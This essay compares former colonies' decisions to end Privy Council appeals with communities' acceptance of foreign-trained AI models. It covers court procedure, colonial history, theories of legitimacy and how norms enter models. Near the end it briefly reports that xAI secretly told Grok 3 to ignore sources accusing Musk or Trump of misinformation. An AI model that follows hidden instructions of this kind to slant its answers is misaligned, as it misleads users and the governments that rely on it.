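# When will communities accept AI trained elsewhere? Lessons from the end of appeals to the Privy Council

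## A court in London and AI models trained abroad: the comparison explained

Many countries use AI systems that foreign companies built and trained. Much of this use is routine, such as translation, drafting and programming. Some of it involves questions that depend on values, such as who belongs to a family, what penalty is fair or which remark is offensive. The people affected may then ask why a system shaped by foreign habits of judgement should decide for them.

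Britain's colonies faced a similar question about a court. The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council (the Privy Council, or JCPC) sits in London and was once the final court of appeal for more than a quarter of the world. Most former colonies have since ended these appeals, largely for reasons of sovereignty, but some still send their cases there. Their choices form a long record of how communities treat a skilled decision-maker from elsewhere.

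### How a case reaches London

The Privy Council is a final court of appeal whose rulings bind the courts below it. Twenty-nine jurisdictions still use it, according to *Same Law* by Rose (2026), one of its judges, including independent states such as Jamaica and Mauritius, British territories such as Bermuda, and the Channel Islands. Parliament set up the court in its present form in 1833, out of an older practice in which subjects petitioned the monarch for justice. *Judicial Committee of the Privy Council* (Ibhawoh, 2020) explains that the judges traditionally reported their advice to the Crown, which then issued an order giving effect to it. The court's *Practice Directions* keep this trace of the older practice for countries that have the King as head of state, while appeals from republics such as Trinidad and Tobago go to the court itself.

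Suppose a Jamaican loses a case in the local court of appeal and wants to appeal to the JCPC in London. The JCPC's *A guide to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council* (2025), written for people without a lawyer, describes three routes. The constitution or a statute may grant a right of appeal. Otherwise, the local court may give permission. If it refuses, the loser can usually ask the JCPC for permission directly, within 56 days. The judges then decide from the papers whether to grant it, almost always without a hearing. In a criminal case they look for a risk of serious miscarriage of justice, and in any other case for an arguable point of law of general public importance.

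The Privy Council's judges turn most applicants away. In the year to March 2026, they received 82 applications, granted 14 and refused 70, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–2026* (2026). The two courts share a building, a staff and most of their judges. A refusal cannot be reviewed, and the judges may explain it in a single line. The JCPC's *Permission to Appeal* (2026), a list of results for June, shows that three judges rejected a Guernsey company's application because it raised no arguable point of law.

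Most appeals, however, don't need the London court's permission. In the same year, 48 arrived as of right or with a local court's permission, while the London court itself admitted 12. Local law therefore strongly affects how many cases the court hears, and it sometimes allows very small ones. Rose mentions that the Cayman Islands allow an appeal as of right in any civil dispute worth £300 or more.

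Five judges, at least four of them Justices of the UK Supreme Court, usually hear the appeal over a day or two. A few judges from the places the court serves have recently joined them: Dame Janice Pereira, a former chief justice of the Eastern Caribbean Supreme Court, and Sir Anthony Smellie, a former chief justice of the Cayman Islands, who sat for a week in January 2026. Lawyers can now argue by video link, and Britain has waived the visa fee for Jamaicans who travel to argue a case in person. But two attorneys quoted in the Jamaica Gleaner's *PARTIAL RELIEF* (2026) objected that Jamaicans still need a visa to reach their own highest court. The judges occasionally travel to hear cases, and Bell (2026), in *Bermuda to host Privy Council hearings in 2027*, reports plans for a week of sittings on that island.

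The judges publish a written judgment with their reasons some months after the hearing. Since 1966, a judge who disagrees has been able to publish a dissent. Before then the court presented every decision as unanimous, partly to spare the sovereign conflicting advice and partly, Ibhawoh writes, to protect its prestige among colonial subjects. A ruling binds every lower court in the country the case came from. Courts in the other jurisdictions have held that it also binds them where their law on the point is the same. A small number of rulings, 54 in the last reported year, can therefore affect the law beyond the countries the cases came from.

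Judges in London learn about local norms mainly from what the parties put before them. In a Cook Islands appeal that Rose helped to decide in 2022, a man named Framhein argued that the fisheries minister should have consulted the Aronga Mana, the islands' chiefs and elders, before setting a tuna catch quota. Under the Cook Islands constitution, the chiefs' opinion on the content of custom is conclusive. The judges read sworn statements from several chiefs, one of which described the custom of praying before taking natural resources and included a traditional prayer about family and responsibility. They accepted this as evidence of customary law but found in it no right to be consulted about fishing plans. They added that the islands' parliament had in any case overridden custom on quotas.

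### How a model comes by its norms

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. In doing so it learns grammar, facts and habits of classification, such as what a form usually means by "dependant" or who usually counts as "family". English dominates that text. Schmer-Galunder (2026) argues in *Culture in the Code* that the language carries a cultural standpoint, which is mistaken for a universal default.

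The developer then shapes how the model behaves, in a stage called post-training. People compare or score the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Developers also write down principles, sometimes called a "constitution", and use them to produce and grade examples, often with another model doing the grading. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) treats such documents as a form of public rule-making by private firms, since they set conditions on speech and access around the world and no public has authorised them.

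The customer adds the last layer by sending the model instructions, and perhaps the text of a local statute, with each case. Clear instructions strongly influence the model. Where they are vague or don't cover a question, its answer depends on the earlier stages, and the developer's staff may never have considered that question. In the tuna case, by contrast, the judges heard argument on the exact point they decided.

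A foreign buyer can get such a model in several ways. It can rent access, sending each request over the internet to computers abroad and paying by use. It can buy office software that has another company's model built in. Or it can download a released model and run it domestically, in which case the download includes the developer's post-training. Governments also sign broader agreements. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) describes a non-binding deal under which the American company will explore training officials and helping new firms. The deal fixes no investment, and its details are still to come. Training officials is very different from letting a model decide anyone's benefits, but officials trained on one vendor's tools may well go on to buy them.

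Companies can also adopt AI before national policy is settled. In October 2026 Christopher Reckord, the chairman of Jamaica's AI task force, said that companies there and across the Caribbean were building AI into their operations while the national policy was still in draft (Jamaica Gleaner, *AI creating workforce and ‘businesses of one’*, 2026). A Jamaican firm had launched its own platform that summer, partly in response to reliance on foreign systems. Its founder, Anu El, told the newspaper that much of Jamaica's data was going overseas (Jamaica Gleaner, *New AI platform launches as Ja prepares public debate on AI rules*, 2026). Foreign systems also bring norms into the country, and a purchase contract is unlikely to list them.

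### The grandmother's claim

In an invented case, a benefits office in a small island state pays hardship grants. The statute bases the grant on the needs of the "household" but does not define the word. The office has a backlog, so it rents a foreign model, gives it the statute and the claim forms, and lets it approve or refuse claims. An official can overrule any decision but has several hundred to review each day.

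A grandmother files a claim. Her nine-year-old grandson has lived with her since his mother left to work abroad. No court ordered this and no agency arranged it, because families on this island seldom formalize such arrangements. The model assigns the boy to his mother's household, counts the grandmother as an adult living alone, and refuses the claim because her pension is enough for one person.

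Nobody disputes where the boy sleeps or who buys his school shoes. Whether the two of them count as a household for a public grant depends on what the grant is for and on whom people there think a child belongs with. This is a value-laden decision, which means it requires a judgement about what is fair, decent or important as well as knowledge of the facts.

Schmer-Galunder offers a reason to expect refusals of this kind, arguing that AI systems treat people as self-contained individuals and a community as the sum of them, whereas most societies in history have understood a person through kinship, exchange and obligation. The argument is anthropological and relies on examples such as ImageNet, an influential collection of labelled photographs whose categories for people included moral insults. It does not include an estimate of how often a present-day model would leave out a grandmother.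 Many models might count the boy, especially if the office had told them to consider local custom. One added sentence in the instructions would probably fix this refusal, but someone has to notice the gap first, and the next gap will involve a different relationship, such as a godparent or a second family across the island.

The Privy Council also decides cases that depend on value judgments. Several of its jurisdictions kept a mandatory death sentence for murder while their constitutions forbade inhuman punishment. Those constitutions also contained a "savings clause" that protected laws predating the constitution from challenge. In a 2003 appeal from Trinidad and Tobago, the judges held by three to two that the law must be read as making death the maximum sentence, which the trial judge could reduce. The following year, a panel of nine overruled that decision by five to four and upheld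 the mandatory sentence.

Able judges differed over how much weight an old bargain about colonial laws should carry against a right, and no fact about any murder explains their division. A lawyer could object that the dispute was about wording and not values, and the majority of five did think the wording clear. But in 2018 the Caribbean Court of Justice considered the clause in Barbados's constitution and refused to let it protect the penalty. That regional court opened in 2005, and Caribbean states may adopt it as their final appellate court in place of the Privy Council. Rose, who recounts the whole sequence, adds that nine Privy Council judges reconsidered the matter in 2022 and unanimously kept to their earlier view.

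### How far the likeness goes

The court and the benefits office's model resemble each other in three respects and part company in at least four.

| | Privy Council | Foreign model in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness: distance | Sits in London, with mostly British judges | Developers abroad who know nothing of the claimants |
| Likeness: foreign norms | English common law, European human-rights rulings | Largely English text, the developer's raters and principles |
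| Likeness: the last word | Final in law | Final in practice, when a refused claimant gives up |
| Difference: origin | Imposed by an empire | Bought by a government |
| Difference: volume | A few dozen appeals a year, after local courts have ruled | The first decision on every claim, and millions across a vendor's customers |
| Difference: responsibility | Named judges sign their reasons | A system that cannot be held responsible |
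| Difference: alternatives | One court | Several competing vendors |

Foreign norms sometimes agree with local ones. In 2022 the Privy Council decided whether Bermuda's legislature could reserve marriage for a man and a woman. The rights in Bermuda's constitution resemble those in the European Convention on Human Rights, so the majority looked to the rulings of the European court in Strasbourg, which finds no right to same-sex marriage in the Convention, and upheld the legislature's choice. The local law stood, but an outside standard decided the case. Similarly, if a model trained abroad happened to give answers that fit the islanders' idea of a household, they would consider those answers right, even though the reasons for them came from elsewhere.

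The comparison is imperfect on who has the last word. In law, the grandmother can challenge her refusal before a tribunal or a court, and if her island is one of the 29 jurisdictions, her case could in principle reach London. But someone living on a small pension will rarely sue over a hardship grant. Cost and distance also kept most colonial subjects from the Privy Council, as Ibhawoh notes, but local courts had already heard their cases, whereas the grandmother may never get a hearing.

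A government chooses to buy a model and can stop paying for it, which seems gentler than conquest, but the grandmother never consented. Competition between vendors doesn't help her either if the rival models all learned from much the same text and would all place her grandson in his mother's household. A model can generate fluent reasons for each refusal, but nobody can question it in court or dismiss it from office. The minister and the vendor remain answerable in theory, but each can blame the other.

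### Entitled to decide, or believed to be

People may call a court or an AI system "legitimate" in the moral sense, meaning that it is entitled to decide (rightful authority), or in the sociological sense, meaning that those subject to it believe it is entitled to decide (acceptance).

Social scientists have long studied acceptance. The German sociologist Max Weber attributed the stability of modern government to people's belief that its rule-bound institutions are proper. In a 1991 book, the political theorist David Beetham argued that belief alone was an insufficient test. He also asked whether power follows established rules, whether beliefs shared by rulers and ruled can justify those rules, and whether people show consent through their actions. Abiri draws on both writers and treats belief as central when discussing AI.

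Either kind of legitimacy can exist without the other. A town might obey its magistrate for ten years without knowing that he forged his letter of appointment. He would have the town's full acceptance but no right to the bench. The United States Supreme Court was in the opposite position in 1954, when it ruled that states could not segregate public schools by race. It had the constitutional power to decide the question, and hardly anyone now thinks it decided wrongly. Yet two years later about a hundred Southern members of Congress signed a declaration calling the ruling an abuse of judicial power, and many districts resisted for years. The Privy Council's old ban on published dissents is closer to the magistrate's case, because it protected people's belief in the court without adding to the court's right to rule them.

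Votes and surveys can roughly measure acceptance, but establishing rightful authority requires an argument. Good performance does not guarantee acceptance. Abiri cites social media as proof. Platforms gave people wider access and far greater reach, yet the public still came to ask why a few firms should set the rules for speech.

Four positions compete over the benefits office, and over the court before it.

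- The competence defence holds that an outside decision-maker is legitimate if it decides better than the local alternative, so a model that makes fewer bad refusals than the island's overworked clerks has earned its place.
- The distance defence holds that an outside decision-maker is legitimate because it has no stake in local quarrels, and a model trained abroad has no cousin in the ruling party.
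- The membership claim is that a community's members, or bodies they have set up, should make the decisions about its values, which leaves it to the islanders to say what a household is.
- The accountability claim is that whoever decides must explain itself to those affected and be open to correction and removal by them, and the grandmother has no such hold over a model or its maker.

Each of these claims can be used as a moral argument about who is entitled to decide or as a prediction about whom people will accept, and a person can accept one without the other. A minister might reject the membership claim as a moral argument and still expect voters to act on it.

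## How and why former colonies ended appeals to London

Most governments that ended appeals to the Privy Council gave their reasons at the time, in parliaments, broadcasts and newspapers. They had five kinds of reason. The most common was national status. Ministers argued that an independent country should not keep its highest court abroad. Governments also objected to particular rulings, complained that British judges knew too little of local life, and cited the cost and delay of taking a case to London. Some also wanted to be rid of a court that could overrule them, but they rarely admitted it, and historians infer this motive mostly from timing.

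Colonies could not always end appeals to London when they wished, because part of the right of appeal rested on British statute, and until 1931 British statutes overrode colonial ones. According to *Asserting judicial sovereignty*, Ibhawoh's history of the end of appeals from British Africa, an Imperial Conference accepted in 1926 that each part of the Empire should decide the future of its own appeals. In 1931 the Statute of Westminster put this into law for the self-governing dominions, including Canada, South Africa and the Irish Free State.

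| Country | Appeals to London ended | What prompted it | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish Free State | 1933 | Statute of Westminster; a 1927 ruling on civil servants' compensation | National status; cost and delay |
| Canada | 1933 (criminal), 1949 (all) | Rulings of 1926 and 1937 | National status; disliked rulings; ignorance of local life |
| India | 1949 | Independence and a new constitution | National status; Indian standards of justice |
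| South Africa | 1950 | A 1934 contract ruling; the 1948 election | National status; ignorance of local law; removal of a check |
| Most of British Africa | By 1966 | Independence, or becoming a republic | National status; ignorance of local law |
| Southern Rhodesia | 1965, accepted by local judges in 1968 | The white government's declaration of independence | Removal of a check |
| Sri Lanka | 1971 or 1972 (accounts differ) | The move to a republic | National status |
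| Malaysia | 1985 | Gradual legislation | National status |
| Australia | In steps: 1968, 1975, 1986 | Gradual legislation | National status; two competing final courts |
| Singapore | 1994 | A 1988 ruling in favour of an opposition politician | National status; removal of a check |
| New Zealand | 2003 | An act creating a Supreme Court | National identity; local conditions |
| Barbados, Belize, Dominica, Saint Lucia | 2005, 2010, 2015, 2023 | The opening of the Caribbean Court of Justice | National status; death-penalty rulings; cost |

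### The Irish Free State

The Irish Free State became a dominion in 1922, after its provisional government had tried and failed to keep appeals to the Privy Council out of the new constitution. Ministers complained that only the rich could afford to appeal. In 1927 the Privy Council ruled for two former civil servants, Wigg and Cochrane, in a dispute over their compensation after the change of regime, and the government refused to enforce the ruling. Patrick McGilligan, the minister for external affairs, attacked a "purely British Court" in a 1930 radio broadcast to the United States. The Irish parliament ended appeals in 1933, despite objections from prominent Protestants who saw the appeal to London as a safeguard.

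The legal historian Thomas Mohr, in *A British Empire Court*, doubts that cost and delay mattered as much as ministers claimed. Dublin is close to London, and Irish appeals never took unusually long. Poor litigants could ask to plead without paying the usual fees, an option some local courts in the Empire did not offer. He concludes that such complaints, in Ireland and elsewhere, often concealed a dislike of any court outside the country.

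### Canada and the Bennett New Deal

Canada took longer to end appeals. A justice minister from Quebec wanted to end them as early as 1875, when the country founded its own Supreme Court, but London objected. The Canadian parliament banned criminal appeals in 1888, but in 1926 the Privy Council held that it had lacked the power to do so. The Statute of Westminster gave parliament that power, and it restored the ban in 1933, though civil and constitutional appeals continued.

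Canada's constitution was then the British North America Act of 1867, a British statute that divided powers between the national parliament and the provinces. Its drafters had wanted a strong central government. But from the 1880s, the Privy Council mostly interpreted the Act in the provinces' favour. It read their power over "property and civil rights" broadly and parliament's general power to legislate for "peace, order, and good government" very narrowly.

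In January 1935, during the Depression, Canada's Conservative prime minister, R. B. Bennett, went on the radio to announce a programme of social legislation that people called the Bennett New Deal, after Franklin Roosevelt's. Bennett lost the election that October to the Liberal Mackenzie King, who had doubted from the start that the laws were constitutional. King asked the Supreme Court of Canada for an opinion on eight of them. The cases then went on appeal to London, where five judges struck down five of the eight laws in 1937.

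Three of the five laws set working hours, weekly rest and minimum wages to carry out International Labour Organization agreements that Canada had ratified. Ottawa's lawyers relied on a clause in the 1867 act that let the national parliament carry out treaties made by the British Empire. Lord Atkin replied that the clause did not apply because Canada had made these agreements in its own name. The power to pass the laws therefore depended on their subject, and hours and wages were matters of contract, which belonged to the provinces. This meant that only the provinces could carry out a labour treaty Canada had signed. Critics especially resented this because Canada's growing independence had left its national government with less power than it would have had under an imperial treaty.

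McConnell (1968), in *The Judicial Review of Prime Minister Bennett's New Deal*, points out that Atkin was plainly wrong to write in the judgment that all the Canadian judges below had apparently rejected the treaty argument. Three of the six had accepted it. Of the five judges in London, only Lord Macmillan may have known Canadian constitutional law well. But Bennett's laws had not fared much better in Canada, where the Supreme Court had already ruled against two of the five, on unemployment insurance and the marketing of farm produce, and had split evenly on the other three.

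The rulings turned a long-standing complaint into a campaign to end appeals. The Ottawa Journal wrote that recent decisions had shown "hardly an inkling of things in Canada", and the Toronto Daily Star objected that the Privy Council was a colonial court and Canada was no longer a colony. The Montreal Gazette, which had opposed Bennett's laws, called abolition unsportsmanlike. In April 1938, C. H. Cahan, a former Conservative minister with no reputation as a social reformer, introduced a bill to end appeals. The Liberal justice minister, Ernest Lapointe, privately encouraged him. Lapointe had helped send the New Deal laws to court, so sponsoring the bill himself would have looked like an admission of fault.

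Cahan's bill did not expressly cover appeals from provincial courts, because he expected strong opposition from the provinces. The provinces later fought abolition until the Privy Council confirmed in 1947 that Ottawa could end all appeals. The Liberals pledged in 1948 to end them, won the 1949 election, and passed their act that December. The pledge was not a major issue in the election. The prime minister, Louis St. Laurent, had unsuccessfully defended Bennett's laws in London as a barrister.

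St. Laurent was French Canadian, but many French Canadians supported the Privy Council. They were a minority in Canada but a majority in Quebec, so a court that strengthened the provinces' powers protected them. They feared that a Canadian court would give more power to the federal government, as English-speaking critics of the Privy Council hoped it would.

The political scientist Alan Cairns, in *The Judicial Committee and Its Critics* (1971), argued that the critics had mixed nationalism with legal criticism, to the detriment of both. He divided them into two camps. One said the judges had misread a clear text and should have followed the drafters' intentions, while the other said they had stuck too closely to an old text and should have adapted it to modern needs. These charges contradict each other, yet some critics made both. Both camps wanted a stronger national government and assumed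 that Canadian judges would supply one. Because the court was foreign, they could present a dispute among Canadians about federalism as a dispute between Canada and Britain.

Cairns had good evidence that the 1937 rulings were not the whims of foreign judges. Ivor Jennings, a British constitutional lawyer, had asked his students to predict them, and the class got five of six right. W. P. M. Kennedy, the leading Canadian authority, predicted all but one before the laws reached any court. King's government did not protest at the result. Cairns also found it impossible to believe that "a few elderly men in London" had caused the longer shift of power towards the provinces. Quebec had always resisted central control, and Ontario's premier, Oliver Mowat, got a hero's welcome when he came home from arguing his province's appeals in London.

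This argument supports the court's decisions more than the court itself. Cairns accepted that the judges were too isolated to do the job well. The bench changed from case to case, and it had no surrounding community of Canadian law schools and journals to inform or correct it. He thought British judges could only be a second-best, interim arrangement. He also conceded that his defence would not persuade people on the left who wanted a government able to transform society. The rulings suited Canada only if its regional diversity mattered more than the social programmes they prevented, and Canadians disagreed about whether it did.

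### India's farewell

On 17 September 1949, two days before the Canadian government introduced its bill to end appeals to London, India's Constituent Assembly debated its own. One member said he had read about the Canadian plan in that day's Hindustan Times.

Indian politicians had raised the demand in the central legislature since 1921, long before independence, and both Gandhi and Jinnah, by then leaders of rival movements, wanted an Indian supreme court, according to a March 1947 report reprinted in Dawn (2022). V. V. Kalikar, who moved a resolution for abolition that month, claimed prematurely that Canada and South Africa had already stopped sending appeals. He also objected to a government plan to let litigants choose between an Indian court and London, because the law would then not be interpreted uniformly. Chatterjee's essay *India*, on the Privy Council's jurisdiction there, describes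 how an Indian bar and bench had grown up around the provincial High Courts, the first of which dated from 1862. India also had a Federal Court, created under a 1935 act, but it dealt mainly with constitutional questions until its powers expanded in 1948.

No one defended the existing system in the debate recorded in the Constituent Assembly of India's *Constituent Assembly Debates On 17 September, 1949 Part I* (1949). B. R. Ambedkar, who introduced the bill, spoke almost entirely about pending cases. About eighty appeals were waiting in London, and the judges there could hear some twenty before the new constitution took effect on 26 January 1950. The bill let the Privy Council finish those twenty or so and moved most of the others to the Federal Court on 10 October.

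Bakhshi Tek Chand, a former High Court judge who knew the Privy Council's work well, gave it the warmest tribute. He said that when India had few lawyers and no Indian High Court judges, the Privy Council had "unravelled the mysteries of Hindu Law", stated the principles of Islamic law and given the country's courts a common standard. It had made occasional mistakes, he said, but had worked with "an absolutely detached mind". He was making both the competence and distance defences. But he supported the bill, saying the connection was ending "as it must" because India was now free.

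Thakur Das Bhargava, from the same province, called the court "the symbol of our judicial slavery". He thought independence in 1947 had been reason enough to leave, and he had tried to bring in a bill of his own. He explained his view most fully in a debate over how to handle requests from prisoners, most of them under sentence of death, for permission to appeal to the Privy Council. The government wanted the London judges to decide those requests and send any case they admitted to India. Bhargava proposed an amendment to move everything to India at once, so that "our own judges may decide our cases according to our standards of justice". Tek Chand answered that the requests would come up within days and that delay would only prolong the prisoners' agony, and the amendment failed.

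B. Das, a member from Orissa, objected to the words "or otherwise" in the clause ending the king's jurisdiction, because he suspected a loophole. He admitted that the lawyers might say he knew no law, adding, "But I know my political rights." Ambedkar replied that the words were needed to prevent a loophole, since part of the jurisdiction came from sources other than the royal prerogative.

People tend to be polite at farewells, so Tek Chand's praise proves little about how well the court had judged Indian cases. The debate is better evidence of what the speakers cared about. None of the five men who spoke on the bill's general merits named a ruling he thought wrong, and the one who admired the court most did not treat its quality as a reason to keep it. His praise also referred to a time when India lacked judges of its own, which was no longer the case by 1949.

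### Africa and Asia

Pakistan and South Africa ended appeals to the Privy Council in 1950. South African law derived partly from Roman-Dutch law, which few British judges had studied. For years this mattered little, because the Privy Council had promised in 1920 to take South African cases only on very important questions. In 1934 it took an ordinary contract dispute, *Pearl Assurance*, and partly overturned the South African judges' ruling on their own law. The next year, a member of parliament moved to end appeals. The National Party called the system a slur on South African judges and a weapon for rich litigants.

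South Africa abolished the appeal less than two years after the National Party won the 1948 election and made apartheid official policy. Mohr thinks the two were connected, because the white government saw the appeal as a threat to its dominance. The party's earlier campaign against the appeal shows that it had other reasons too, but the prospect of foreign judges reviewing apartheid laws made abolition more urgent.

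Ian Smith's white minority government in Southern Rhodesia declared independence from Britain in 1965 and issued a constitution designed to stop appeals to the Privy Council. In 1968 a group of men sentenced to death tried to appeal anyway. The Rhodesian judges refused to delay the executions, reasoning that the government would ignore any ruling in the men's favour, and the government hanged them despite a pardon from the Queen. In talks with Britain later that year, Smith's refusal to accept appeals to the Privy Council was the main obstacle to an agreement.

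Elsewhere in Africa, appeals mostly ended at independence or when a country became a republic, as in Ghana in 1960 and Nigeria in 1963. Malawi's leader, Kamuzu Banda, told parliament in 1965 that he saw no need for judges "6000 miles away" to review his country's cases. Ibhawoh found that senior lawyers tended to favour keeping a reformed court, while nationalist politicians wanted to end appeals altogether.

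Kenya kept appeals to the Privy Council for only two years after independence in 1963. British officials had pressed for them, chiefly to protect white settlers' property, and the constitution allowed them on a narrow range of matters, including the bill of rights. Kenyan critics also had a legal grievance. In a 1951 case about Islamic law, the Privy Council held that Kenya's courts must follow a ruling it had made earlier in a case from India, even though Muslims in East Africa practised that law differently and India's legislature had overturned the ruling there.

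### Australia and New Zealand

Australia's constitution of 1901 barred appeals to London in certain disputes between the national and state governments unless Australia's High Court allowed them. Joseph Chamberlain, the British colonial secretary, had resisted wider limits, arguing in part that British investors wanted the security of a final appeal in London. Acts of 1968 and 1975 ended appeals from the High Court, first in federal matters and then in nearly all others. The losing side in a state court could still appeal to either the High Court or London, and in 1978 the High Court declared that it would no longer follow London's rulings. Australia then had two final courts that could disagree, the problem Kalikar had foreseen for India, until the Australia Act of 1986 ended the last appeals.

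New Zealand had plenty of provocation to end appeals earlier. In 1982 the Privy Council decided in the *Lesa* case that a woman from Western Samoa was a New Zealand citizen, which meant that many other Samoans were too. The New Zealand parliament reversed most of the ruling's effect within months, but appeals continued for another two decades.

*The Later Privy Council and a Distinctive New Zealand Jurisprudence* (Baragwanath, 2012) gives the view of a former New Zealand appeal judge who publicly argued first for keeping appeals and later for ending them. He calls the Privy Council's influence largely benign and lists cases in which it corrected errors, some of which had harmed Māori. His main complaint is about a 1941 ruling on the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the Crown and Māori chiefs. The Privy Council held that judges could not enforce the treaty unless parliament had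 written it into law, and that ruling bound New Zealand's courts for decades.

Baragwanath also recalls a dispute about negligent building inspections. English judges treated a defective house as a bad investment, for which the local council owed the buyer nothing. New Zealand's judges thought a home deserved more protection, and they took pains to show that conditions in New Zealand were different. In 1996 the Privy Council allowed them to depart from English law. In a later case, after appeals had ended, he and his colleagues could ask directly how important a home is to New Zealanders.

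### The Caribbean Court of Justice

Most British colonies in the Caribbean kept the Privy Council when they became independent. Opposition grew after 1993, when the court decided the Jamaican case of *Pratt and Morgan*. Both men had spent many years on death row. The judges held that executing a prisoner after a delay of more than about five years would be inhuman punishment under Jamaica's constitution. Critics said the judges in London were out of touch with Caribbean values. The ruling left the death penalty in place, as Mohr notes, but it made many executions impossible because appeals often took so long.

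In 2001, member states of the Caribbean Community, a regional bloc, signed an agreement to found the Caribbean Court of Justice. The court sits in Port of Spain, Trinidad and Tobago. It hears final appeals and interprets the treaty that governs the region's common market. Barbados and Guyana adopted it for appeals when it opened in 2005, followed by Belize in 2010, Dominica in 2015 and Saint Lucia in 2023. Guyana had ended its appeals to London in 1970 and had since relied on its own Court of Appeal, so joining the regional court again placed its judges under a court outside the country.

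Several founding members of the Caribbean Court of Justice, including its host, Trinidad and Tobago, have never made it their final court of appeal. Jamaica's parliament passed laws to make the change in 2004, but the Privy Council struck them down the next year because they gave the new court less constitutional protection than Jamaica's other senior courts had. Voters in some other countries rejected the change in referendums.

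In 2018 the Caribbean Court of Justice ruled against Barbados's mandatory death sentence, which would have disappointed anyone who hoped the new court would bring back hanging. Barbados has nevertheless kept the court as its final court of appeal.

### How much weight each reason can bear

Unpopular rulings better explain when people complained about the Privy Council than when countries ended appeals to it. South Africa ended them sixteen years after *Pearl Assurance*, Canada twelve years after the New Deal rulings, and New Zealand twenty-one years after *Lesa*. Mohr notes that national courts also make unpopular decisions, but the losers seldom propose abolishing the court. The Southern members of Congress who denounced the 1954 ruling on segregated schools did not ask to abolish the US Supreme Court. An outside court has less room for error, because a bad ruling leads people to ask again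 why it should decide their cases at all.

The complaint that judges in London lacked local knowledge was sometimes true, as in Kenya's Islamic law case. But Atkin misread a judgment that was in front of him, and knowing Canada better would not have helped. Local judges can also be unfamiliar with parts of their own country. Sir Charles Hibbert Tupper, a Canadian justice minister of the 1890s, asked whether a judge from British Columbia knew much about Nova Scotia's fishermen. And those who speak for local values may be speaking for the most powerful local group. In 1903 a New Zealand judge protested that London treated colonial courts with "something akin to contempt", and the country's judges and lawyers formally protested against a Privy Council ruling that had rebuked them over Māori land.

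Cost and distance probably added to other reasons for ending appeals more often than they decided the question. They were a burden, especially for people with small claims, but long cases are expensive in any country's highest court. Former colonies also kept ending appeals as air travel and better communications made London easier to reach over the twentieth century.

What replaced the Privy Council can show whether a government ended appeals to escape a check on its power. India gave the Privy Council's powers to its own judges on the day it ended appeals, and New Zealand created a new Supreme Court. In Rhodesia, Ian Smith's government left the High Court with the final word only after its judges had shown that they would not obstruct the government. The date on which appeals ended therefore does not, alone, show whether the change strengthened local judges or removed a check on the government.

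Almost every former colony that ended appeals gave national status as a reason. Britain strengthened this argument by never letting the Privy Council hear ordinary British appeals. Richard Haldane, a British politician who later sat on the court, regretted that a body considered good enough for the colonies was "not allowed in Great Britain and Ireland to be good enough for us". A British committee of 1930 doubted that dominion judges would command universal respect. But national status was also the easiest reason to give in public, so a minister with a less attractive motive would have given it too.

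### The limits of the record

In India and much of Africa, appeals to London ended within a few years of independence, while governments were also replacing British governors, officials and army officers. They might have ended appeals as part of that change even if nobody had objected to the court's judging. Australia, New Zealand and the Caribbean states ended appeals much later, so independence alone cannot explain their decisions. Ibhawoh links Africa's quick exit partly to a bench with almost no African judges, but Caribbean states stayed for decades with a bench that was hardly more representative of them. The record therefore does not establish that communities reject outside judges, however able, once they are free to choose.

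The evidence also comes mostly from politicians, lawyers and newspaper editors. India's Assembly decided the matter in one morning, British and Kenyan negotiators bargained over Kenya's appeals at a conference in London, and New Zealand's parliament ended appeals without a referendum. Cairns could not establish whether most Canadians approved of the rulings that strengthened the provinces. Ministers' speeches are poor evidence that the public resented the court, even where the ministers sincerely believed it did. A country's decision to keep appeals is just as hard to interpret. The Privy Council gives small states experienced judges at little public expense, and a government may keep it for that reason without thinking the court has any special right to decide its cases.

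Countries also often kept appeals to London until they had enough lawyers and judges of their own. Cairns blamed weak legal education for Canada's long hesitation, and a former justice minister told Ontario's lawyers in 1914 that some of the judges in London were better lawyers than any in Canada. India's bar and bench had decades to grow before it ended appeals. The pattern is loose, since several African states left with only a small local profession. Where it holds, people may have wanted their own judges all along and waited until they had them. Or they may have accepted London only as long as its judges were better than the local alternative, as the competence defence recommends.

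## Whose values AI models carry, and where they already decide

Lawyers in Canada and New Zealand could read the Privy Council's reasons and dispute the assumptions behind them. A language model's assumptions are harder to find because few of them are written down. Researchers infer them from how developers build a model and from how it answers questions on which countries disagree.

### How norms get into a model

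A model first learns norms from its training text, which is mostly English and overrepresents people who write a lot online. *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) mentions Reddit and the programming site GitHub as sources whose language may differ from the language of law. Training on text in a local language does not always teach a model local norms. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) cites research by Naous and colleagues in which even models trained only on Arabic defaulted to Western culture. When one test sentence described friends going for a drink after evening prayers, models suggested alcohol.

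The people who write and rate example answers during post-training have influence out of proportion to their numbers. A few dozen examples can teach a model to follow instructions politely, or to talk like a cowboy. These workers often live far from both the developer and the users. Curl and colleagues trace ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" to workers in Nigeria and Kenya, where the word is more common in formal English.

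But raters can only choose among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed 3,000 people in each of five countries, including Brazil and India. Participants compared four answers, each reflecting different values, to an everyday request such as one for help with writing. Their preferences varied much more than the default answers of 21 leading models. Hiring raters in more countries will therefore do little if the answers they compare all reflect much the same values.

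Post-training also seems to give models political opinions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) cites a study by David Rozado in which most chat models leaned left on political questionnaires. Versions of the models without post-training were closer to neutral.

Some norms are written down. The principles Anthropic published for an early version of its model Claude drew on the UN's declaration of human rights and the technology industry's safety practices. Curl and colleagues find many of these principles uncontroversial but object that a company chose them. A developer can also change a model's behaviour after training by adding standing instructions to every conversation. In 2025 users discovered that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had told its Grok 3 model to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company's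 head of engineering blamed an employee who had not asked permission, and xAI withdrew the instruction. A government that rents access to a model might never learn of such a change.

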